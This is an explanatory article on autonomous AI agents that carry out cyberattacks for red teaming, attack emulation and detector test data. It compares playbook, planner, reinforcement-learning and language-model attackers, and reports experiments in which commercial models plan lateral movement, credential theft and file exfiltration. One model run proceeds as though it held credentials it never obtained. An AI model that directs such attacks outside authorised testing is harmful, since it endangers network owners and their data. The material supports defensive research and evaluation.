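# Autonomous AI agents that carry out cyberattacks for red teaming, attack emulation and test data

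## Red teaming, attack emulation and the shortage of attack data

An autonomous attacking agent is software that chooses and carries out the steps of a cyberattack with little or no human direction. Such software is useful to criminals, but defenders also build it and run it against networks they own, or copies of networks, to see which attacks succeed and which set off an alarm. They keep recordings of the attacks so that researchers can use them to test new alarms. The practice grew out of older ones in which people attacked by hand or scripted the attack in advance, and most of its vocabulary comes from those earlier practices.

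The example is the network of a small office with two dozen staff, about thirty workstations and a few servers, one of which holds the payroll. One employee looks after security alongside other duties.

### Five ways to attack an office

NIST, the US standards institute, defined penetration testing in a 2008 guide as testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. Most tests look for combinations of flaws, since several together can give more access than any one alone. A tester hired by a firm might use a flaw in the office's mail server to get in, then look for another that leads from there to the payroll. The firm gets a report of flaws to fix, but it also risks a server crash because the attacks are real. NIST thought one test a year might be enough, given the cost and the danger.

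Red teaming means attacking an organisation with its permission to find out how well it prevents, notices and handles attacks. The office's red team would have a goal, such as copying the payroll, and the staff would normally get no warning. NIST's definition of a *red team exercise* covers attempts to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, so the exercise tests the employees who should notice the intrusion as well as the server. In practice, red teaming overlaps with penetration testing, since NIST's own guide lists the defenders' ability to detect attacks among the things a penetration test can measure.

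Attack emulation means testing defences by carrying out real attack techniques on real or virtual machines, in the manner of known attackers. The firm might start with a threat report, a published account of how a real group operated. If the report describes a gang that robs payroll departments, a tester repeats the gang's steps on the office machines while the security employee notes which steps raise an alarm. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) distinguish emulation from red teaming. Emulation begins with intelligence about particular attackers and checks the defences at every stage, whereas a red team works without that intelligence and tries to reach its objective unseen.

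*From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which presents the emulation system Aurora, adds a difference in what the attackers know about the target. Penetration testers and red teams attack a target they don't know, while people who emulate attacks to produce data can know everything about it in advance, and they build a machine with a certain flaw if an attack needs one.

Commercial breach-and-attack simulation tools attack the customer's network on a schedule and report which protections failed. Many of them run real techniques on the customer's machines, so they are closer to emulation than their name suggests.

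Simulation in the strict sense replaces the office with a software model, a list of machines with their flaws and connections, so no real machine is attacked. A successful attack changes a machine's entry from "clean" to "compromised". A researcher can run thousands of such attacks with few resources. But the model produces no traffic or logs unless its builder adds some, so an alarm system has no data to analyze.

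### Test networks and the ATT&CK catalogue

Few firms would let a researcher repeatedly attack their real payroll server. Researchers can instead use a test network, also called a cyber range, which is an isolated set of real, virtual or simulated machines built to be attacked. A copy of an office network might consist of virtual machines with the same operating systems, an invented payroll, and programs that imitate staff reading their mail. Operators can reset it after each attack. Fidelity is how closely the copy and the attacks on it resemble the real thing.

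Defenders mostly describe what attackers do inside a network using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. A tactic is an attacker's goal during an intrusion, and a technique is a way of reaching it; MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* call them the "why" and the "how". For example, obtaining passwords is a tactic, and extracting them from a machine's memory is one technique for it. Sub-techniques are more specific forms of a technique, and a procedure is the particular way an attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include them all.

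MITRE's researchers began the catalogue in 2013 for their own emulation exercises. One team imitated documented attackers on a closely monitored part of the company's working network, and another tried to find the traces. The two teams needed the same names for the same behaviour. The first public release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, the catalogue's section on enterprise networks had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

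Strom and colleagues warn against treating the list as a checklist, with one alarm for each technique. The list includes looking up a computer's network settings because intruders do this, but office technicians do it too whenever a connection fails. If every lookup raised an alarm, security staff would struggle to find the one caused by an intruder.

### What a detector reads, and how often it is wrong

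A detector, or intrusion detection system, reads records of activity and flags likely attacks. Some detectors read network traffic, which shows which machine contacted which, how much data passed between them and sometimes the content. Others read machine logs, in which the operating system records each login, each program started and each file opened by a program. Still others join the log entries into a graph that shows which process (a running program) accessed which file or connection. An attack on an office network might appear in the graph as a path of events that might each look ordinary alone: the mail program saved an attachment, the attachment started a process, and the process read the payroll file and then contacted an unfamiliar machine.

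*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of detection. Signature detection looks for patterns that someone has already defined as bad, so it misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. It can catch new attacks, but an attacker may be able to get the system to treat malicious behaviour as normal by introducing it gradually.

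Two rates measure the performance of either kind. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of attack events that the detector flags. The false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of benign events that it flags; benign activity is the ordinary use of the network. What the security employee wants to know is a third quantity, the probability that a given alarm is real. Bayes' theorem connects them:

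P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × TPR ÷ [P(attack) × TPR + P(benign) × FPR]

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and P(attack) and P(benign) are the shares of all events that are attacks and ordinary use, respectively.

Axelsson calculated this for a hypothetical installation much like the office. It produces a million log records a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Suppose the detector catches both.

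| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 0.001% | about 1 | 2 | 67% |

A detector that judges 99.9 per cent of harmless events correctly is therefore wrong in 98 of every 100 alarms. The table already assumes that the detector catches every intrusion, so a higher detection rate cannot solve this. A lower detection rate does little harm to the accuracy of the alarms. At the lowest false positive rate, a detector that catches only 70 per cent of intrusions is still right in 58 per cent of its alarms. Axelsson's numbers are assumptions. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he used studies of operators in power stations and mills, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well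 before half of its warnings are false.

Measurements from a working security centre look no better than his example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) gives figures from Yang and colleagues, who counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent of these, or roughly two to thirteen a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 27 per cent were attempts that led to no compromise, and 49 per cent were correct matches on activity that had a business reason, such as an administrator copying the payroll for a backup. Researchers have known the arithmetic for a quarter of a century, yet *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argued that the field still lacked a clear idea of how low the false alarm rate has to be.

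### Why attack data are scarce

To measure both rates, a researcher needs recordings in which attacks and benign activity occur together, plus the ground truth, meaning a record of which events belong to an attack. The recordings need a lot of benign activity, because ten thousand harmless events are too few to distinguish a detector that errs once in 100,000 from one that never errs. Someone has to stage the attacks, because waiting for real ones is slow and nobody can be sure afterwards of having found every trace.

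The first large attempt to do this for many researchers at once dates from 1998, when the US defence research agency DARPA paid MIT Lincoln Laboratory to evaluate detectors. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, explains why they built an imitation of a working network. They had considered recording a real network while attacking parts of it, but that would have exposed private information and might have stopped important work. They had also considered removing the private details from real traffic and inserting attacks afterwards, but someone would have had to examine every email, file transfer and browsing session, and the insertion could have left artefacts in the data.

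The test bed reproduced the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Scripted programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing and editing files at plausible hours, and a few real computers appeared on the network as thousands. The test bed had no internet connection, so the team copied pages from thousands of websites into it. Some of the emails contained artificial text that matched the word statistics of about 10,000 real messages. People did the tasks that were too complex to script. The team recorded network traffic, one machine's audit log and nightly copies of three victim machines' disks.

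All this took a lot of work, much of it on the attacks. Each attack took between a week and a month to develop, automate and check. The evaluation used 32 types of attack according to the paper's main text and 38 according to its abstract. Even the lower count implies at least 32 weeks of work if the team had developed them one after another.

Six research groups tuned their detectors on seven weeks of labelled data and then searched two weeks of unlabelled data for attacks. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems found 63 to 93 per cent of the attacks whose types were in the labelled data. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two of the four categories, attacks that disrupt a service and attacks that give an outsider access to a machine.

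A second round followed in 1999. Eight sites took part, and the targets included Windows machines. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues count more than 200 attacks of 58 types in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. MIT Lincoln Laboratory published the recordings with the list of attacks, and its *DARPA Intrusion Detection Data Sets* page calls the two collections the first standard ones for evaluating network intrusion detection. Researchers could now compare detectors on the same data, though they later found faults in public data sets.

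In 2002 the laboratory completed a successor, LARIAT, which made test runs easier to configure and control. Its artificial users followed Markov models, which pick each action at random with probabilities that depend on the previous action, so the users did not all behave alike. LARIAT did little for the general shortage, because only the US military and some academic groups could use it. The laboratory's later tool, LLSIM, was a simulation that ran on a single computer and was far cheaper to operate, but it generated no network packets, so it could not be used to test detectors that read them.

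Attacks also go out of date faster than most things researchers use as benchmarks. This matters because the 1998 result showed that a good score on familiar attacks was a poor guide to performance on new ones. ATT&CK's growth gives a rough idea of how quickly attacks change, though part of it comes from MITRE extending the catalogue from Windows to other systems and cloud services. The October 2026 release added, among other things, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

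Wang and colleagues examined fifteen intrusion detection papers from leading conferences. The April 2025 version of their study reports an average gap of 4.75 years between the release of a data set and the publication of the detector paper that used it. The same few data sets recurred across the papers, and recordings from later DARPA exercises were the most common choice. The study's percentages correspond to 37 uses of data sets, and in only five of these had the researchers made and published their own.

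The survey is small, and where Wang and colleagues report this finding, they do not say how they chose the papers. Most of the data sets record processes and files, so the finding applies mainly to detectors that work on graphs. An old recording may also contain techniques that attackers still use, and some of the delay arises because a new detector can be ranked against earlier ones only on data that the earlier ones were tested on. The survey is decent evidence that one active branch of the field relies on a few ageing data sets, but it does not measure how much worse the detectors would do against current attacks.

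Newer recordings would still not suit every detector, because one that reads process events cannot use a data set that holds only network traffic. Wang and colleagues therefore want data sets to include instructions and a matching environment for running the attack again, so that each user can record the data a particular detector needs. Public libraries of attack techniques partly meet this need, but they offer single steps, and many detectors work by connecting the stages of a long intrusion. Testing those detectors requires an attack chain, a sequence in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Some tools execute whole chains, but they mostly follow playbooks, which are chains written in advance in a form that a tool can execute. Security experts usually write these playbooks by hand.

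## What makes an attacking agent autonomous

An attacking agent is autonomous if it chooses its steps based on what it has found so far. Software that only executes steps someone fixed in advance is automated, even if it carries out a whole attack without a human operator. Security writers often blur the two terms. For example, *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) defines "automated red teaming" as an autonomous agent with a set of attack operations. A tool's name is therefore a poor guide to how it works, and it is more useful to ask what decides the next step while the attack is running.

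Suppose an attacking program is inside an office network and has just found a password on the receptionist's computer. If it follows a fixed playbook, it takes the next listed step, even if the password would open the payroll server. A planner adds the password to its stored facts, searches for a sequence of steps that now leads to the payroll server, and takes the first step. A program with a learned policy has practised by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and takes the action its training favours in that situation. A language model reads the output of the last step as text and writes the next instruction.

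### A fixed playbook: AttackMate

AttackMate, a tool from the Austrian Institute of Technology, executes a playbook from top to bottom. The playbook's author can attach a condition to a step or have the tool repeat the step until the output shows success (Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues, 2026, *AttackMate*). In one example, the tool looks for a web server on a machine and examines the server further only if it is where the author expected. The tool is applying a decision that the author made when writing the playbook. Landauer and colleagues advise using conditions only for single steps, because playbooks with many branches become complicated.

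A playbook's advantage is that it is predictable. The office's security employee can read the entire attack beforehand, and the tool will attempt the same steps next month. Running a playbook takes almost no effort, but writing one takes someone who knows both the attack and the target. Addresses and similar details are in a separate part of the file, so the same playbook can be used on another network that has the same services. But if the useful password is somewhere the author didn't think of, AttackMate won't look for it there.

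### Planners: Caldera and Bounty Hunter

Caldera, MITRE's open-source platform for attack emulation, grew out of an attempt to let software make more of its own decisions. *Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation* (Applebaum, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes a program intended as a substitute for red-team exercises, which were expensive, hard to repeat and dependent on scarce expertise. The program took over after the initial break-in and moved through the network by itself.

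*CALDERA* (Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, 2022) describes a system in which a central server stores facts about each operation, such as the accounts and machines discovered so far. Small programs on the compromised machines collect instructions from the server, carry them out and send back the output. The server extracts new facts from the output, and a planning module picks the next action from a library. Confusingly, Caldera calls the small programs "agents", although they decide nothing. The planning module on the server is what could make the system an attacking agent.

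*Automated Adversary Emulation* (Miller, Alford and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2018) explains why the planner cannot work out the whole route before it starts. An attacker who tests a machine for a known flaw can prepare for both possible results, but one who copies the passwords stored on the receptionist's computer might get none, or several for accounts the attacker had never heard of, and nobody can list those outcomes in advance. Caldera's planner therefore worked in a loop. It updated its facts, listed the actions then possible, built and scored some plans, and executed only the first action of the best one. It then discarded that plan and repeated the process using what the action had revealed.

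The early planner guessed at the parts of the network it had not seen. It repeatedly generated a plausible network, planned an attack on it, and counted each plan's first action as a vote for what to do next. In simulation, this method beat both a fixed sequence and a greedy method that did not plan ahead. But it was too slow and inaccurate for real use, and the version in Caldera instead searched through action sequences of a fixed length. Miller and colleagues found that this version could take over their laboratory networks completely and was easier to vary and extend than the hard-coded decision logic it replaced. However, they had run no rigorous trials, and the search became unmanageable as the plans grew longer.

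Caldera later became less autonomous. By 2022, according to Alford and colleagues, its library of actions was growing faster than MITRE could write the complete formal descriptions that goal-directed planning needs. The planners supplied with Caldera at that point either worked through the available actions in a fixed order of priority or grouped them into stages. MITRE's *How to Build Planners* explains that users who want other decision logic have to write a new planner. MITRE also offers Caldera for running attacks by hand. Whether Caldera is autonomous therefore depends on the planner.

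Bounty Hunter is one such planner. Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025, revised 2026), in *Bounty Hunter*, built it as an add-on for Caldera after drawing up four requirements for attack emulation:

- The software should pursue a goal without human help or a prewritten sequence, and cope with failed actions.
- It should cover a wide range of attackers' tactics and techniques, including the initial break-in.
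- Users should be able to adjust its behaviour, for example to match a particular group or the skill of trainees.
- Its route should vary when an exercise is repeated, but users should also be able to reproduce a route exactly.

Researchers reviewed thirteen earlier methods and tools and found none that combined autonomy with wide coverage. They chose the requirements and graded their own system, so the review is more useful as a list of what emulation needs than as a ranking.

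Bounty Hunter gives the goal a reward of 1,000 by default and every other action a reward of 1. It values an action by its own reward plus 0.4 times the value of the best action that it makes possible. Suppose the goal is to copy the payroll folder out of the office, which first requires finding the folder and then compressing it. The values are:

- copying it out: 1,000
- compressing it: 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401
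- finding it: 1 + 0.4 × 401 ≈ 161

At first, finding the folder is the only available step towards the goal, and the program chooses it because its value of 161 is higher than the value of 1 given to unrelated actions. The values rise towards the goal, so the program moves in that direction without a scripted route. It can also be too direct. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues warn that it may copy out a folder containing only one file, when a real thief would have collected more first.

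The researchers' main test used a small Windows network with two workstations and a domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts. Bounty Hunter received a range of addresses to scan and the goal of forging a credential that gives control of the whole network. It got in and looked for an administrator's password in stored files. When that failed, it switched to another way of obtaining the password and reached the goal. The run took about twelve and a half minutes on an ordinary laptop. The antivirus software was off, and the researchers had added 22 actions to Caldera's library of more than 1,700, including those the goal required, so the program had to find and order the actions but not invent them.

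With its random option switched on, Bounty Hunter picks each action with a probability proportional to its value. In 1,000 runs it produced 999 different sequences, ranging from four to 57 actions and averaging nearly 16. Raising the goal's reward to 10,000 made it pursue the goal more directly, which cut the average to about five actions and the number of different sequences to 628. Users can reproduce the same choices by fixing the random seed. They can therefore make a planner nearly as predictable as a playbook, or much less predictable. The planner can use only the actions in its library, and most of the effort goes into describing each new action precisely enough for it to use.

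### A learned policy: CyGIL

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. In reinforcement learning, software learns this rule by trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties. Defence Research and Development Canada used this method to replace the decision-making in Caldera, but kept its server, its library and the programs on compromised machines. *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes the test bed, CyGIL. The policy had sixteen actions to choose from. Each action taken subtracted one point and reaching the domain controller added 100, so the successful route with the fewest actions scored highest.

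Trial and error is slow on virtual machines, where every action takes real time. Li and colleagues therefore trained a first policy briefly on the emulated network and used recordings from that training to generate a simulator of the network. They trained a new policy in the simulator, in under an hour, and tested it on the virtual machines. If it did badly, they trained it there a little longer, added the new recordings to the simulator and trained again in the simulator. The whole process took about 15 hours, compared with more than 96 for training on the virtual machines alone.

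Coping with changes to the network was harder. An earlier version of the policy received a detailed table of every machine and what the attacker knew about it. That version failed when, for example, it discovered the machines in a different order, even if the best route was still open. Li and colleagues then reduced the input to which kinds of information the attacker had collected and whether the last action had found anything new. They ran the new policy ten times in each of four altered networks, with changes such as new addresses and names, extra or missing machines, and machines moved to other parts of the network. The policy reached the domain controller by the best sequence in all forty runs, sometimes repeating an action that had failed by chance.

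This is a good result for a narrow kind of change. Every altered network still had the weaknesses that the attack relied on, and the machines on the route could still reach one another, so the policy never had to find a new way in. In exchange for this robustness, the policy also lost the ability to choose a target. In the office, it could decide to try the receptionist's password, but Caldera would then try it on every machine within reach, which a careful attacker would avoid.

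A trained policy is quick to run and, at least in these tests, consistent, but the security employee can't read it beforehand as they could a playbook. Training takes the most effort, and a new goal or set of actions would generally require more of it. Holm and Helgeson write in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* that producing enough examples for accurate reinforcement learning is daunting even for people who have their own test network. Their tool Lore learned from labelled examples instead. It uses written rules to determine which actions are possible and a trained model to rank them, and they think the rules contributed far more to its success.

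### A language model that reads each result

Language models need neither a formal library nor training on the target network. They can write instructions that nobody has stored and use error messages or file names that no programmer anticipated. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an attack a language model can direct by itself, in an experiment that varied who made the plan.

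The researchers built an isolated Windows network and gave the attacker a foothold on one machine. Both scenarios involved lateral movement, or going from one compromised machine to another. In the simpler scenario, the attacker had to obtain an administrator's credentials, move to a second machine, read a protected file and clean up. The harder scenario required several moves in a row, each depending on something found earlier. The researchers divided the simpler scenario into nine tasks and the harder one into ten.

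One copy of a language model planned the attack and wrote the instructions, a separate program carried them out, and another copy of the same model judged whether each task had succeeded. There were three modes:

- **Expert plan:** a person supplied the list of tasks and the test for completing each one.
- **Own plan:** the model received the objective and some background knowledge, and wrote its own list.
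- **Fully autonomous:** the model received only the objective and a description of its foothold. It had to explore the network and draw up a map of it before planning.

The table gives the tasks completed out of the tasks planned. A dash means that there is no reported result.

| Model | Simpler: expert plan | Simpler: own plan | Simpler: fully autonomous | Harder: expert plan | Harder: own plan | Harder: fully autonomous |
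|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

Across the two scenarios, the expert's plan gave the highest share of completed tasks in seven of the nine rows, but no model finished the harder scenario with it. Each of the other two modes did better than the other in four of the eight possible comparisons.

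These fractions come from the best of several runs, so they show what a model managed at least once, not how often it would succeed. Outside the expert mode, the models also set their own tasks, so a model can raise its score by splitting an easy stage into five tasks. The fully autonomous run that completed 16 of 20 tasks never got into the final target. The run that completed 19 of 20 failed to obtain the administrator's credentials, which the expert's plan treated as essential, but it found another way to read the protected file. This is the experiment's clearest example of what autonomy adds, since a fixed playbook would probably have stopped at the missing credentials.

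Autonomous attacks also took longer and used more tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. In the simpler scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the expert's plan in 17 minutes with 129,000 tokens, while its fully autonomous run took 199 minutes and 1.25 million tokens. Much of the waste came from retrying the same failed step with superficial changes. In another run, the same model spent 29 minutes searching for credentials without success, then carried on as if it had them. It tried an old password on a new machine, the password didn't work, and the attack ended.

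Part of the expert's advantage was knowing the route, which a real intruder would have to discover. The expert's plan set the tasks, but the model still had to work out how to do them, and one setup task took four attempts. Mamun and colleagues compare the models to junior operators who need explicit instructions. All five models date from 2025, though, and this technology changes a lot in a year, so the comparison between modes is likely to stay valid longer than the scores. Variation between runs will matter for any defender who wants to repeat a test.

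### Hard cases

A language model can write a playbook that another program then executes mechanically. Aurora, the emulation system by Wang and colleagues, comes close to this, since it uses language models to assemble attack chains from threat reports and tool documentation. Landauer and colleagues note that AttackMate contains no planner but could execute scripts that a planner had produced. If nothing chooses a step during the attack, the attack is automated rather than autonomous. This arrangement is practical because the model does the time-consuming writing and a person can check the playbook before it runs. But if the playbook fails and a script sends the error back to the model, which writes a new playbook, the model and the executor together form an autonomous agent, even though the executor is still mechanical.

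A planner that re-plans after a failure is harder to distinguish from a good playbook. When Bounty Hunter's search for a password failed, it tried another method, but an AttackMate playbook could have produced the same run if its author had written that alternative as a condition. The two would differ if something happened that the playbook's author had not listed, such as the discovery of an unknown account. The planner can combine actions it already has into a new route that uses the account, so it is reasonable to call it autonomous. It is less free than a language model, which can also write new actions.

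The third difficulty is that a human may supply the initial access. CyGIL, Caldera and the language models in Mamun and colleagues' experiment all started on a machine that was already compromised. Bounty Hunter broke in by itself, but it used short sequences that its users write in advance, so its opening moves were closer to a playbook than the rest of its attack. A program that is given a foothold can still choose every later step, so it makes sense to call it autonomous from that point on, although the foothold may determine the result of the attack.

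Holm and Helgeson tested this by running four attacking tools from four different accounts on a network of 56 machines, in 283 runs of six hours each. Caldera, with its rule-based batch planner, compromised further machines when it started as an administrator of all the Windows workstations, but none when it started as an ordinary user or with full control of a single Linux machine. Lore compromised nearly all the machines from every starting point. Lore is Holm and Helgeson's own tool, and they acknowledge that the network resembled ones it had encountered before, so the gap between the tools is probably exaggerated. This problem does not affect the comparison between Caldera's own runs, where the same software on the same network went from some success to none when the human gave it a weaker account.

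## Modular attack steps and how they are chained

Most attack steps work only under certain conditions, so an account with too few rights can stop an attack. For example, installing a program on another user's computer may require administrator rights, and logging in to a server requires a password. If a library lists the conditions and results of every step, software can work out which steps it can chain together. The steps are modular because the software can reuse the same step in many different attacks.

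*AI-based Attacker Models for Enhancing Multi-Stage Cyberattack Simulations in Smart Grids* (Sen, Pohl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a seven-step chain from a Caldera attack on a virtual power grid. The attacker looks up the compromised machine's name, finds out which networks it is on, and scans them for other machines. Separately, the attacker creates a login key. Guessing the other machines' passwords depends on both the scan and the key, and the attacker can install a program on those machines only after that step. The last step, removing the key, has no listed dependency. Most of the researchers' attack steps also ran unchanged in a laboratory with physical equipment, although the researchers had to recompile one program for a different processor.

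### A planning problem

Finding a chain of this kind is a standard problem in classical planning, a branch of AI that is much older than language models. A planning problem has four parts:

- **Conditions (F):** statements that can be true or false, such as "the attacker knows a password".
- **Actions (A):** things the attacker can do, each with preconditions and effects.
- **Starting state (I):** the conditions that are true at the beginning.
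- **Goal (G):** the conditions that must be true at the end.

A state *s* is the set of conditions that are true at a given moment. An action *a* is possible if *s* contains all its preconditions, or pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. The action then produces a new state:

*s′* = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Here add(*a*) is the set of conditions that the action makes true, and del(*a*) is the set that it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the final state contains the goal. Many planners read such problems in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

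Suppose an attacker already controls the receptionist's computer in the office and wants the payroll. The library has five steps:

| Step | Preconditions | Conditions added |
|---|---|---|
| Map the network | has foothold | server located |
| Search the computer for passwords | has foothold | knows password |
| Trick a colleague into revealing a password | has foothold | knows password |
| Log in to the payroll server | server located, knows password | reaches server |
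| Copy the payroll | reaches server | has payroll |

None of these steps makes a condition false, but a step that restarted the receptionist's computer might delete "has foothold". The starting state is "has foothold" and the goal is "has payroll". One valid plan takes four steps:

| After this step | Conditions that are true |
|---|---|
| Start | has foothold |
| Map the network | has foothold, server located |
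| Search for passwords | has foothold, server located, knows password |
| Log in to the server | has foothold, server located, knows password, reaches server |
| Copy the payroll | has foothold, server located, knows password, reaches server, has payroll |

The attacker could search for passwords before mapping the network, since neither step depends on the other. The login has to come after both.

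Now suppose the search finds no password. The state is still "has foothold, server located". A fixed playbook without an alternative would try the login, which would fail, and then try to copy a file from a server it had never reached, so one problem would show up as three failed steps. A planner can instead rule out the search and plan again from the current state. Tricking a colleague would also add "knows password", so the new plan is to trick a colleague, log in and copy the payroll. The attacker doesn't need to map the network again. If the colleague isn't fooled either, no remaining step adds "knows password", and the planner can establish that no plan will reach the payroll.

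Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* that classical planning algorithms find a valid sequence whenever one exists. This guarantee depends on an accurate description of the problem, because classical planning assumes that the planner knows everything relevant about the target and that each action always has its stated effects. An intruder in an unfamiliar office can't rely on either assumption. For example, a search of the office might turn up an expired password. The planner would add "knows password" to the state, and the login would then fail for a reason that the description doesn't include.

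*MazeRunner* (2026), which presents a newer attacking agent, similarly describes formal planners as logically consistent but brittle against unknown targets, and language models as adaptable but still showing serious weaknesses as planners in live tests. Several recent systems therefore divide the work between the two.

### Aurora: a planner with a library written by a language model

The main obstacle to using a planner is that every step must be described formally, and MITRE could not keep up with this work for Caldera. Aurora uses a language model to write these descriptions. According to the latest version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, the model reads the documentation of existing attack tools and turns the tools' capabilities into formal steps, producing a library of 5,555.

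The researchers checked a sample of 150 steps and found that 93 per cent of the preconditions and 86 per cent of the effects were correct. With a sample this small, the true figures could be several points higher or lower. These rates are good for a library of this size, but the errors matter because a planner cannot detect them on its own. A wrong precondition can make the planner attempt an impossible step or skip a useful one. A wrong effect is probably worse, since the planner may base the rest of the chain on an effect that never occurred.

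Such a large library makes the search difficult because it allows about 171 billion three-step sequences. Most are impossible since some precondition is missing, but the number still grows quickly as a chain gets longer. Aurora divides the attack into twelve stages and plans them one at a time, so it doesn't have to search for the entire chain at once.

There are usually many valid chains, but most don't resemble the attack the defender wants to imitate. Aurora therefore uses a language model to extract the attacker's techniques from a threat report, and the planner earns a reward for including them. In the office, if the report described a gang that deceives employees, the planner would favour tricking a colleague over searching the computer, though both provide a password. The rewards raised the average number of techniques from the report from 13.02 to 16.98. They can't add a technique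 if the library has no step for it, or if nothing earlier in the chain makes that step possible.

When a step fails during an attack, Aurora plans again, as the planner in the office example did. Attack execution is semi-automatic, according to Aurora's project page, and some of the published attack scripts contain blocks of manual steps for the operator.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it achieves its objective. By this standard, Aurora succeeded in all attacks aimed at lateral movement and in 59.2 per cent of those aimed at impact, ATT&CK's term for disrupting or destroying systems and data.

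They also measured whether the steps in a chain depended on one another, comparing Aurora's chains with those of Caldera and PurpleSharp, another tool that runs predefined playbooks, and with chains that experts had written for MITRE. The first measure was whether the means of running a step, such as access to a machine, could be traced to an earlier step. Caldera and PurpleSharp both scored zero, while Aurora and the experts scored above 94 per cent. The second measure was whether steps shared artefacts, such as a file that one step creates and another uses. The two older tools scored 20.3 and 54.6 per cent, while Aurora and the experts scored above 93 per cent.

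These measures favor Aurora because its planner adds a step only if the chain so far provides what the step needs. Caldera's steps may have worked well as separate exercises despite a low score. But the comparison shows that Aurora's chains resemble expert work in one important respect, which is useful for testing detectors that follow an attack from one event to the next.

### Letting a language model write the playbook

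A language model could also write and order the steps by itself, but this worked badly in late 2024. Sen and colleagues, who built the virtual power grid, tested Code Llama, DeepSeek Coder and StarCoder 2, three open code-writing models that could run on an ordinary graphics card. The models had between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which was small even then. The researchers gave them Caldera's steps and attack plans for reference and asked them to analyse some of these and write new ones.

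None of the models produced code that the researchers could use immediately. Some of it was partly usable, but someone still had to adapt it to the way Caldera passes facts from one step to the next. The models therefore had the most trouble with the part that chains the steps together. Sen and colleagues concluded that such models might help a developer but were too unreliable to supply code directly to a running attacker. They did not test the much larger commercial models of the time, so their result applies only to models that would run on cheap hardware.

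By July 2026 the results were much better. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Choi, Lee et al., 2026) describes a system that uses large commercial models to write complete playbooks from threat reports. The system first reads a report in sections and lists the attacker's goals, leaving out details such as addresses and account names. It then combines this list with a description of the test network, which a person has to write, to produce concrete steps and the dependencies between them. Finally, it puts the steps in a single order and sends them to Caldera to run.

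If a step fails, the system classifies the failure and returns it to the model with the error message and a record of earlier repair attempts. The model rewrites the step and Caldera tries again, up to three times. This feedback makes the system more than a playbook generator, but it is still less flexible than the planner in the office example because it only repairs the failed step and does not look for another route to the goal.

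The researchers used eleven reports on real intrusions from the Korea Internet & Security Agency, averaging 41.5 pages each. The reports were organised by ATT&CK tactic and technique, which made the task easier for the models. The test network had three Windows machines with antivirus software switched off, and five of the eleven attacks used only one machine. The researchers ran every model on each report five times.

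Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the best overall results. Its playbooks had 27.3 steps on average. At first 69.63 per cent of the steps ran successfully, and after the repairs 84.22 per cent did. The failures fell into these categories:

| Type of failure | Failures | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error: the machine cannot interpret the step as written | 245 | 101 | 41% |
| Dependency error: a permission or the result of an earlier step is missing | 117 | 32 | 27% |
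| Missing environment: the step refers to a file, machine or service that is not there | 31 | 19 | 61% |
| Timeout: the step takes too long | 26 | 4 | 15% |
| Unrecoverable: the system cannot identify or repair the cause | 57 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 476 | 156 | 33% |

These counts do not quite match the headline result. Eleven reports with five runs each and 27.3 steps per run come to about 1,500 steps. Repairing 156 of them would raise the success rate by about 10 percentage points, but Choi and colleagues report a rise of 14.59 and don't explain the difference. The repairs clearly helped on either figure, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

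The benefit also varied widely between reports. Success rose by almost 34 points for a report on a customised ransomware attack, where most of the 53 dependency errors came from a single repeated mistake in how the model wrote credentials. Once the model found the correction, it could reuse it. Success rose by only 3.2 points for a report on an attack through central management software, where many of the failures were unrecoverable and the model could rarely repair the others.

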